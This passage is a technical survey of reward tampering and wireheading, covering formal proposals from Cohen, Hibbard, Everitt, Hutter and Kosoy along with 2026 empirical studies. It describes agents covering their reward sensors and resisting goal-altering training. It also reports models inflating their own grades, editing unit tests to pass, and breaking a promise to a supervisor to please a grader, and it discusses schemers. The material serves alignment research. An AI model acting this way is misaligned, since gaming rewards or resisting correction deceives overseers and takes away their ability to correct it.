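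Both bridges fit the agent's whole history. If the agent moves, the program on the new computer will have all the old memories and will record a 1, whichever bridge is true. The agent therefore can't test which bridge is true and has to rely on its prior, even though it should move under one bridge and never move under the other. The paper test avoids this problem because the same machine puts up the paper and records the result. An agent that wants to control its reward for longer than its hardware will last may have to decide whether to move.

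The third test fails for a selfish physicalist agent if its best plan is to simulate a history full of 1s. That plan is equally good whether its real reward follows the box or the camera, so the agent has no reason to find out which. It would still have a reason to seize and defend a computer to run the simulation.

The fourth test runs into difficulty when the agent has copies. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a world much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, so the agent no longer has a single well-defined input or output. Suppose two rooms each contain a computer running the same program with the same history. In the first room the agent can cover the lens, and in the second a pane of glass keeps the paper out of the camera's view. The program knows this but cannot tell which room it is in. It tries the test in both rooms. In the first it gets a total reward of 9,990, and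 in the second it goes back to work and gets 5,994.

If the program gives each room a probability of one half, it expects 7,992 from the test, the same as an agent that gives $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ and $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ equal probability. But the program is uncertain only about which camera is "mine", not about any fact of the physical world. If "the agent" means one of the two machines, there is a right answer that the test will reveal. If it means the program, there are two rewards, and neither bridge is correct on its own.

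Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids the question of which copy the agent is. A selfish agent of the kind Kosoy and Appel describe would value the test at 9,990, because only the best-off copy counts. But the theory requires a fact about which programs the universe is running, and Kosoy and Appel aren't sure this fact is objective. If an agent's hypothesis includes a claim about a program's output, then under that hypothesis the physical state always reflects the claim, so which programs the universe is running seems to depend partly on what the agent believes. They suggest that rational physicalists who knew one another's beliefs might have to agree on the answer, but haven't proved it.

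## Would a goal about the world, instead of a signal, remove the choice?

Cohen's agent investigates where its reward comes from because it pursues only reward. Designers might therefore replace the reward with a goal about the box itself. An agent with that goal could know that a sheet of paper changes what the camera sees and still have no reason to use it, because the paper wouldn't change the 0.6 on the box.

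People seem to have goals about the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of the house. He can see and hear invented events in a film on television without changing his opinion of how the dogs are doing.

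### Scoring the model instead of the percept

Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. It first looks for the single program that best explains its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the agent's actions, and $\rho(q)$ is a prior that favours short programs. Call the winner $q_0$. Its internal states, written $z$, stand for things the agent cannot see directly. In the second step the agent scores those states, weighted by how probable they are:

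$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Suppose the score is the number on the box, and the agent has covered the lens with a paper showing 1. From what it learned earlier, it thinks the box still shows 0.6 with probability 0.9 and has dropped to 0.1 with probability 0.1. Its utility is $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.1=0.55$. The 1 on the paper adds nothing to this, and the paper blocks the agent's view of the number it cares about. The agent might try the paper once to learn how the camera works, but it has no reason to leave it up. Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples and says he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

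A goal about the world is difficult to specify because designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model. They can write the model in advance for chess, but they could not define such a function at all for a world they knew nothing about. The physical world falls in between. For it, Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications (descriptions, photographs, sounds or tables of numbers) to match to structures in the model it eventually learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

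More than one thing might also match the specification. Suppose the designers supply a hundred photographs of the box's display and specify that higher numbers are better. Once the agent understands the building, the display fits the photographs, but so does the image on the camera's sensor. The agent knows that paper changes the image and leaves the display alone, so both readings of the specification predict the same percepts for every action, and no experiment with the paper can tell them apart. An agent that settles on the display will do its work, while one that settles on the image will cover the lens. The choice between distal and proximal now depends on what the specification refers to rather than on what causes the reward, and evidence about the camera can't settle it.

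### A theorem and its exception

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts Hibbard's argument into a simple formal setting. The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A principal, the person or program that judges the agent, looks at the state and issues a reward. The reward reaches the agent through a delusion function $d_s$, which works like the delusion box. A state therefore consists of the condition of the sensor, $d_s$, and the inner state $x$, which is everything else.

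Let $B$ be the agent's beliefs about what its action will bring about. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{x}u(x)\sum_{d_s}B(x,d_s\mid a)=\sum_{x}u(x)\,B(x\mid a).$$

Summing over the delusions removes them from the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing only its sensor. Everitt and Hutter call this result "no direct wireheading".

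They then give a utility function that is also about the state of the world but has the opposite effect:

$$u^{\text{RL}}(s)=d_s(u'(s)),$$

where $u'$ is whatever function the principal uses to issue rewards. This function is highest in states where the sensor turns every reward into a 1. An agent with this goal doesn't care about percepts as such. It wants the world to be a certain way, and the way it wants the world to be is that its own sensor is stuck at the maximum.

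So a goal about the world is not enough unless it also leaves out the sensor, and the theorem assumes that someone has specified which part of the world is the sensor. AIXI's boundary separated the agent from everything else. This boundary lies within the world, but the result depends on it just as much. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, though Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument covers both.

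They also show that the utility can depend slightly on the sensor's condition. If that condition can change the utility by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent will give up at most $\varepsilon$ of what it otherwise values in order to delude itself. One could try to build such a function by adding up scores over many small pieces of the state, so that a small sensor hardly counts. This works only if the designers care about all parts of the world roughly equally. A goal about the number on the box does not meet this condition because it puts all its weight on one small display.

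### Rewards as evidence about the goal

Writing down a utility function may be very hard when the goal is vague or when the designers can't read the agent's internal model. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose value reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward but uses it as evidence about an unknown true utility function. The agent has a prior $C(u)$ over candidate functions, and a reward $r$ in state $s$ rules out every candidate that doesn't assign $r$ to that state.

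By itself, this still leaves the agent behaving like an ordinary reinforcement learner. After any reward, the only candidate functions left are those that assign exactly that value to the state, so the agent's expected utility equals the reward. In the chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a function on which losing scores −1 and 1/3 to one on which losing scores 1. A neutral outcome scores 0 on both. The agent's best plan is to lose the game and fix its sensor at 1, because the false reward rules out the first function and leaves only the one on which losing scores 1.

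Their remedy is to allow an action only if, for every state it might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for all }r.$$

The rewards the agent expects to receive must match the rewards its beliefs about the goal imply. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 breaks this rule, because the agent is certain to receive a 1, but its beliefs about the goal give that reward a probability of only one third. With such actions excluded, the agent cannot expect its actions to shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction, and the value of an action becomes $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$. Losing is then worth $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

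Everitt and Hutter compare a permitted action to looking in the fridge for milk, and a forbidden one to looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk before one's eyes. They also ran a toy version with 20 states, four sensor conditions and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state whose sensor gave the maximum reading. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. To set up this agent's prior, the researchers had to supply two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate.

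Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to the goal being about the camera's image and $1-p$ to its being about the box. It knows how cameras work, so it expects a reward of 1 for certain with the sheet of paper up, but its beliefs about the goal imply a reward of 1 only with probability $p$. The rule therefore forbids the paper unless $p$ is already 1. Oddly, the agent avoids the proximal conclusion because it may not run the experiment that would lead to it.

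The agent's rewards cannot refute the proximal goal either. Everitt and Hutter note that functions like $u^{\text{RL}}$ fit every reward the agent could ever receive, whether or not it has deluded itself. This is another form of Cohen's complaint about proximal hypotheses. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little initial weight to matter. Their results cover only a single action, and they leave longer sequences to later work.

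### The reward process as a diagram

In the examples so far, a single sensor stood between the world and the reward. A real reward process has more parts, and an agent could interfere with each in a different way. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) separate these parts with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximize, circles for everything else, and arrows for causal influence. The diagrams have separate nodes for the state of the world, the reward function as implemented on a computer, the input to that function and the resulting reward.

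An agent can have a reason to influence a node only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that node to a reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may have no reason to influence the node.

The running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent flip the function's settings itself. A standard agent switches both settings to "reward" and collects both rocks and diamonds.

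One solution, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is current-reward-function optimization. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function implemented then. An agent deciding at time $k$ replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The function $\Theta_k$ is already in place when the agent decides, so the agent can't change it. Rewriting the function to always return 1 would affect only later functions, which the second sum doesn't contain.

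There are two versions of this agent. The first foresees that its later self will follow whatever function is in place by then, so it has a reason to preserve its present one, as in the earlier result on self-modification. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The second plans as if it would always follow its present function, so it has no reason to protect or change it. It lets the user correct the mistake and ends up gathering diamonds. Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that guards its goal against accidents and one that accepts corrections.

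Neither version solves the problem of the sheet of paper, which changes the function's input but not the function itself. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea and apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. The table compares the agents over 10,000 steps in the camera example, assuming the box shows 0.6 while the agent works and 0.1 while it does nothing.

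| What the agent adds up | Work | Rewrite the function to return 1, then do nothing | Cover the lens with a 1, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards it will receive | 6,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Its current function, applied to the camera's reading | 6,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Its current function, applied to its belief about the box | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the agent in the last row prefers to work. It needs a reward function that interprets its beliefs correctly, and it needs observations that sometimes show how the task is going, since otherwise nothing would make its beliefs track the box.

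### Who labels the nodes?

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on which part of the environment one interprets as that function. An ordinary Markov decision process does not specify which part that is, so whoever draws the diagram has to add this information.

In the camera example, what the agent does can depend on whether the designers count the character recognition program as part of the reward function or part of the input. Suppose the agent in the table's second row could replace that program with one that always outputs 1. If they count it as part of the reward function, the agent judges the future with the present version, which would go on reading 0.1 from an idle box, so it leaves the program alone. If they count it as part of the input, the agent expects a 1 at every step and makes the replacement, even though the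 machine's wiring and the edit are the same in both cases.

The sheet of paper in front of the lens raises a similar problem, because a camera still shows what is in front of it when someone puts a picture there. Everitt and colleagues use this example to explain why they define input tampering by the relation between the input and the features of the world that matter for the task. We can call the paper tampering only if we have already decided that the number on the box matters and the number in front of the lens doesn't. The diagram can then help show that an agent has no incentive to cover the lens, but someone has to settle the distal question before drawing it.

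They also assume that the channels for actions and observations are fixed, and that the reward function and world model affect the world only through the agent's actions. They mention that the second assumption could fail because an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

### Four things a goal can be about

Once we draw a boundary between agent and world, we can sort agents by what they value. A machine that wants many paperclips to exist values states of the environment. One that wants to see paperclips values observations, so a convincing virtual reality would satisfy it. A third might value its own internal states and rewire itself to reach them, and a fourth might value only its actions, like a robot whose only goal is to twitch. Cohen's agent values observations, since its reward is part of the percept.

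The sorting depends on where the boundary between agent and world is drawn. The memory cell that holds the reward is an internal state if the computer belongs to the agent, and a state of the environment if it doesn't. An agent that came to regard its whole computer as part of the world could describe any of the four goals as a goal about the environment, including the goal of keeping that cell at 1.

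Behaviour rarely shows which kind of goal an agent has. Someone who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality seems to value the real world, but she could also value only her experiences and intensely dislike the experience of entering it. The first explanation is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it but not a proof. A goal about the world therefore doesn't make it easier to establish which hypothesis an agent acts on.

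### Rewards that the agent never perceives

If an agent values the box and not the image, it must sometimes pursue a reward it can't see. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy asks when this is possible. Her everyday example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she may never see the result.

An agent cannot learn how to achieve some goals of this kind. Suppose it has two actions and observes the same thing whatever it does. On one hypothesis it should always take the first action, and on the other always the second. It can never learn from experience which hypothesis is right. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value leaves the agent's choices the same, but hides how much the agent loses by not knowing. For example, if the hypotheses are equally likely, and the right action is worth 1 and the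 wrong one 0, both actions are worth 0.5 after the replacement.

Kosoy's solution is to define states by their observable consequences, much as the ε-transducer merges histories that lead to the same predictions. She then lets the reward depend only on these states, and requires that the reward of a random mixture of states be the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

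The experiment can destroy what the agent is trying to make. In her example, a paperclip-making agent works levers on a closed box full of scrap metal, machinery and mice. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but it also sets the machinery moving chaotically and ruins whatever the agent has made. The agent can open the shutter now and then to learn which levers work, but to have paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and never see them.

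The number on the magic box qualifies as a reward of this kind. The agent can't see it while the sheet of paper covers the lens, but it could take the sheet down and look. A number in a permanently sealed box, with no effect on anything outside, would not qualify. The number in front of the camera also qualifies, and the agent can check it even more easily. Kosoy's theorem shows that an agent can coherently value either number, so the designers have to specify which one.

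Her definition also relies on fixed channels, since it identifies a state by what the agent would observe after each action. If death means receiving one special observation forever, everything that could happen afterward counts as the same state and gets the same reward. A robot bodyguard would then have no reason to step in front of a bullet, because whether its client survived would not affect its reward after its own death. Kosoy considers letting the agent continue as a "ghost" that observes the world without affecting it, but calls this a very fragile construct. She finds it more promising to have the agent learn from an adviser which irreversible actions are acceptable.

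### Stable pointers to value

In each of these proposals, something inside the agent (a specification, a reward function that reads beliefs, or an experiment) has to refer to something outside it. For an embedded agent, both are physical things in the same world, and the agent or an accident can change either one. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "stable pointers to value" for the problem of making the reference hold.

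Everitt and colleagues show that a pointer can break even when nothing in the environment changes. Suppose an agent stores its belief about the box as two numbers, the probability of a high reading followed by the probability of a low one. It is 90% confident of a high reading, so it stores (0.9, 0.1), and its reward function favours a large first number. Further training then reverses the order, so the agent stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The first number is now the probability of a low reading, so the same reward function makes the agent seek low readings. An agent that foresaw this might resist the training to protect its goal, or it could accept the training and adjust its reward function to match.

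Hibbard's later *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* brings part of this machinery into the agent's model. The agent adds the values it has computed from past interactions to its record of observations, so its learned model must include an algorithm that produces those values. Such an agent can represent its own scoring as something that happens in the world, but being able to predict the scores does not determine what they should be about.

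Another approach is to make the goal what the user really wants, which the agent doesn't know and can't influence, and to treat everything the user says or types as evidence about it. The agent then has no reason to falsify the evidence, because doing so would only mislead itself. It may have a reason to collect more, and Everitt and colleagues worry that it might forcibly interrogate the user. A deeper difficulty is that the agent never observes the user's real wishes, so it can't learn from experience how the evidence relates to them, and the designers have to specify that relation. If they specify that the user wants whatever number someone types at the keyboard in Oxford, the agent will take control of the keyboard and believe it has done what the user wanted.

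The agent could instead use the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Taking over the keyboard can't change what would have happened without the takeover, and Everitt and colleagues think an agent could learn to estimate this from ordinary experience of how users give feedback. But the method requires a definite answer to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent that proved it should leave the lens alone could not soundly answer that question, even though it knew exactly how its world worked.

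Kosoy suggests that simplicity might determine what the reward refers to. Designers would define the reward within one limited description of the world, and the agent would extend it to all other situations by choosing the shortest program for an experiment and a way of scoring the result. She leaves open whether this would work, and the camera example gives some reason for doubt. If the original description covers only situations with a clear lens, "read the camera" and "clear the lens, then read the camera" give the same results. The agent would choose the first program because it is shorter, and that program rewards covering the lens. The designers could rule it out by adding situations with paper over the lens, but a program that clears the lens and then accepts whatever signal the wire carries would still fit.

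## Does a policy trained by reinforcement learning observe its reward at all?

AIXI receives its reward as part of every percept. When a language model is trained, the reward usually goes to a separate program, the optimiser, which uses it to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model writes). The model may never receive the reward as an input, and in that case it is unclear what, if anything, chooses between $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$.

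The update rule shows that the reward is not an input to the network, though textbook descriptions make this easy to miss. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the language model as the agent and says that the environment reacts to its action and produces a reward. When human ratings define the reward, they are used to train a second network, the reward model, which then serves as the environment. This looks like AIXI's arrangement, in which the agent receives the reward.

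### One update

Let $x$ be a prompt, and let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ responds with $y$. A grader, which may be a reward model, a unit test or a program that checks mathematics, gives the response a reward $R(x,y)$. The classic policy-gradient rule, REINFORCE, then changes the weights in proportion to

$$\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

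as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for language models. The gradient is the direction in which a change of weights most increases the probability of that response. The baseline $b(x)$ is roughly the reward one would expect, so a response that beats it becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely.

Take a network with a single weight $\theta$, which in each episode either does its work or puts the sheet of paper in front of the camera. It covers the lens with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is one half when $\theta=0$. As before, work earns 0.6 and the paper earns 1. Let the baseline be 0.6. If the network covers the lens, the gradient is $1-0.5=0.5$, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises by

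$$(1-0.6)\times0.5=0.2,$$

and the probability of covering the lens rises to about 0.55. The next episode starts from the same prompt as the last one. The reward of 1 has changed $\theta$, but it hasn't become part of anything the network reads.

Working does not change the network, because $0.6-0.6=0$. Every change therefore makes it more likely to cover the lens with the paper, and after about sixty episodes it does so 95% of the time. Cohen's argument predicts the same behaviour, but this network learned it without comparing two explanations of its rewards, because it had no record of them.

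This route to tampering depends on luck in a way that Cohen's does not. His agent can have good reason to run the paper test even if it has never touched the camera, whereas REINFORCE can only strengthen what the network has already done. If the network initially covers the lens once in a million episodes, it will take about a million episodes to get the first update that makes covering the lens more likely.

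A language model writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A single reward multiplies the whole sum, regardless of which tokens were responsible for the reward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a remark there about what the grader probably checks gets the same multiplier as the answer.

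Suppose half of all responses succeed, success earns 1 and failure 0, and the baseline is 0.5. Remarks about the grader appear in 40% of successes and 20% of failures, so 20% of all responses are successes with a remark and 10% are failures with one. The average multiplier on a remark is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5-0.1\times0.5}{0.3}\approx0.17,$$

and training makes such remarks more common. If they appeared equally often in successes and failures, the average would be zero.

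### Which system is the agent?

Whether anyone holds the two hypotheses depends on which system one calls the agent, and the boundary is partly a matter of convention.

If the agent is the network during one episode, it observes only the prompt and the results of any tools it uses, and none of these includes the reward. The two hypotheses therefore make predictions about a number the agent never receives. It may still have a belief about graders, picked up from text or built into its weights by earlier training, but it can't put up a sheet of paper and see what reward follows.

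If the agent is the network together with its optimiser, it does receive the reward. The sheet of paper changes the number that the optimiser uses, so an engineer could correctly say that the proximal hypothesis is true of this system. But REINFORCE keeps no world models and plans no experiments, so the engineer holds that hypothesis and the agent does not. This agent may also exist only until training ends. As *two notions of a goal* points out, after deployment a system with a training cut-off only optimises its actions, whereas continual learners such as people go on learning from feedback while they act.

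A model can also learn within its context, the text in front of it, while its weights stay fixed. If the score of each attempt appears in that text, the score is a percept and the context is a history. The model can cover the lens, read that its score has gone from 0.6 to 1, and reach the same conclusion as AIXI. The model itself can then hold both hypotheses, but they are about the displayed score, which may differ from the number that goes to the optimiser.

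An actor-critic system, which trains a value function to predict future reward, falls between these cases. *Reward Function Design* notes that such a system judges complex plans by its value function, which the actual reward corrects only after a plan has been carried out. People who avoid an addictive drug for fear of addiction do something similar, since the drug would be rewarding but their learned values count against taking it. In the camera example, the value function must assign a value to covering the lens before the agent has tried it. A value based on a reward of 0.6 agrees with $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and one based on a reward of 1 agrees with $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, so the system could implicitly encode one of the hypotheses.

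### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the assumption that a network trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He expects training to produce agents that care mainly about other things and care about reward only weakly, if at all.

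Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which describes what the number does. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do so, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Later the AI learns that the button exists and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it would, since training never strengthened computations that want the button pressed. If the AI can foresee the consequences, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into an agent that presses the button instead of putting trash away. Everitt's work on self-modification found that an agent refuses such a change if it judges changes to itself by its current goal.

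Turner rejects the common argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that seek reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly care about other things.

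Turner accepts that an AI that hits the button while exploring early in training would become more likely to hit it again, as the one-weight network did with the paper. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model what pressing it does. He also accepts that AIXI, the ideal collector of reward, would seize its reward. But he knows of no real system trained by reinforcement learning that has AIXI as its limit. If there is none, AIXI is a poor guide to what trained networks will become.

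*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a follow-up by Sam Ringer, argues that the network never sees a reward. If it were conscious, it would wake up with no memories in an environment, act, fall unconscious, and wake up again with slightly different dispositions. Ringer compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without giving any dog a biscuit.

His example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, much as the box and the camera always showed the same number, and the agent had never tested one against the other. Ringer allows that training could produce a network with an internal goal closely correlated with reward, but he thinks one has to explain how.

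Turner later added that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, and that he had not analysed what happens when a pretrained language model is trained this way. This gap is important because his trash-collecting AI starts out with no thoughts about its button, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders. Remarks about them can therefore appear in its reasoning from the beginning, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them.

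### Cohen's reply

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responded to both posts. He suggested dropping the word "reward" and asking what a capable agent needs. An agent playing an unfamiliar video game needs some observation, most obviously the score, to learn what counts as success. For Cohen, reward is any observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal, and the agent could interfere with whatever delivers that observation.

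He also doubted that a system could collect far more reward than any person unless it was trying to. He thinks that saying a chess program just wants to win is the same as saying it believes that reward comes from winning. He prefers the second description because it makes clear how strong a bias the program needs toward that one hypothesis.

Cohen thinks an agent that keeps heading to the right after its target has moved is not open-minded enough. In his view, it should try the more plausible option and adjust its behaviour based on the result. He suspects that the agent in some of these experiments cannot do this because it no longer observes its reward, and he expects such agents to be of limited use for some tasks.

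He argued that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world could generate such cases and train a policy on them before they arise. This would remove the million-episode delay for the one-weight network, since the model could simulate episodes in which paper covers the lens. But the model would have to predict the reward in those episodes, so the choice between $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ would arise in that prediction instead.

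Turner and Ringer are right that nothing in REINFORCE shows the network its reward or gives it a reason to want any. Cohen's first assumption, that the agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward, therefore needs a separate argument. Cohen has one for agents that must learn new tasks as they go. Ringer's objection does not apply to an agent that can read its score. To some extent the two sides are discussing different numbers, the reward that the optimiser receives and the score that the agent can see. An agent could tamper with its visible score long after training has ended, when no optimiser is left to receive a reward.

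Cohen, though, is too quick to treat evidence about the goal as the goal itself. In a video game the two coincide, because success means a high score. But a user's remark that the second draft was better is evidence about what the user wants, and an assistant can use it without trying to get more such remarks. Cohen's conclusion also requires the agent to find "the score is the goal" about as plausible as "the score is evidence about the goal".

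A short context also works against him, because a model near the end of its context, like any short-sighted agent, has little time left to benefit from a test.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied what happens when a model's own output determines its reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds per run. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. In the Control condition, the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was its reward.

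In Selfgrade, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in Control. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. More than half of the excess was therefore present in Honest, where grades did not affect the reward, and control over the reward added about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may come from the strictness of the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary can share few of those words.

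The models inflated their grades less where right answers were clearer. On film reviews, the inflation was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and near zero or negative in Honest. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

Africa and Ting prove that if some action always brings the maximum reward, and honest work always brings less, an optimal agent will choose that action every time. Their models could learn this behavior without reasoning about reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same self-evaluation prompt, which didn't indicate whether the grade would count, so the difference between the conditions must have come from the weight updates. When grades counted, high ones earned more than the baseline, so the updates made them more likely, just as with covering the lens. The updates also reinforced any answer that came with a high grade, however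 bad, which probably helps explain why accuracy stagnated.

In Selfgrade, each model's reward equaled the grade it wrote, and both models behaved as if they believed this. But the results would look the same if neither model had any belief about its reward.

### Does behaviour follow beliefs about the grader?

A better way to find out whether a system holds the proximal hypothesis is to change what it believes about its grader and see whether it acts differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses this method. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

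To change those beliefs, they trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents described what various parties prefer but never showed a model acting on those preferences. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, Python's compact syntax for building lists, while users prefer explicit loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it.

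Let $p_1$ be how often a model uses a given style after learning that the grader prefers it and another party prefers the alternative, and let $p_2$ be how often it does so after learning the reverse. Their measure is the difference between the two in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less. The gap in the grader's favour rose clearly on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer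 programming exercises.

They then tested the model when honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Log-odds gap |
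|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. After it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted it finished. It is also a pretrained language model, the case Turner had not analysed. The one-weight network couldn't have produced this result, because it has no belief about a grader that could be changed.

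The same method found larger shifts toward the grader's preference in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they passed unit tests by editing the test files. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, the average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than editing tests.

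To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. The measure identified the right party for two of them, but the third, trained to please users, slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues also review less direct evidence from other models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

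METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in a separate August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents in one incident seemed mainly to want to learn how their scorer worked. Interest in a scorer is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because an agent might study the scorer just to find out what the task requires.

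Even the late o3 checkpoint does not show everything Cohen's argument requires. It acted on a belief about what the grader approves of, but it got that belief from documents, not from its own experiment. It also tried to satisfy the grader, whereas Cohen's agent takes control of the reward signal.

The measure also doesn't show why a model wants approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts models that seek approval for its own sake with schemers, which seek it only as a means to a long-term goal. Schemers need an extra step of reasoning, which training might remove if they never use it. Both kinds would follow the grader while it has power over them, but a schemer would have no reason to continue once that power ended.
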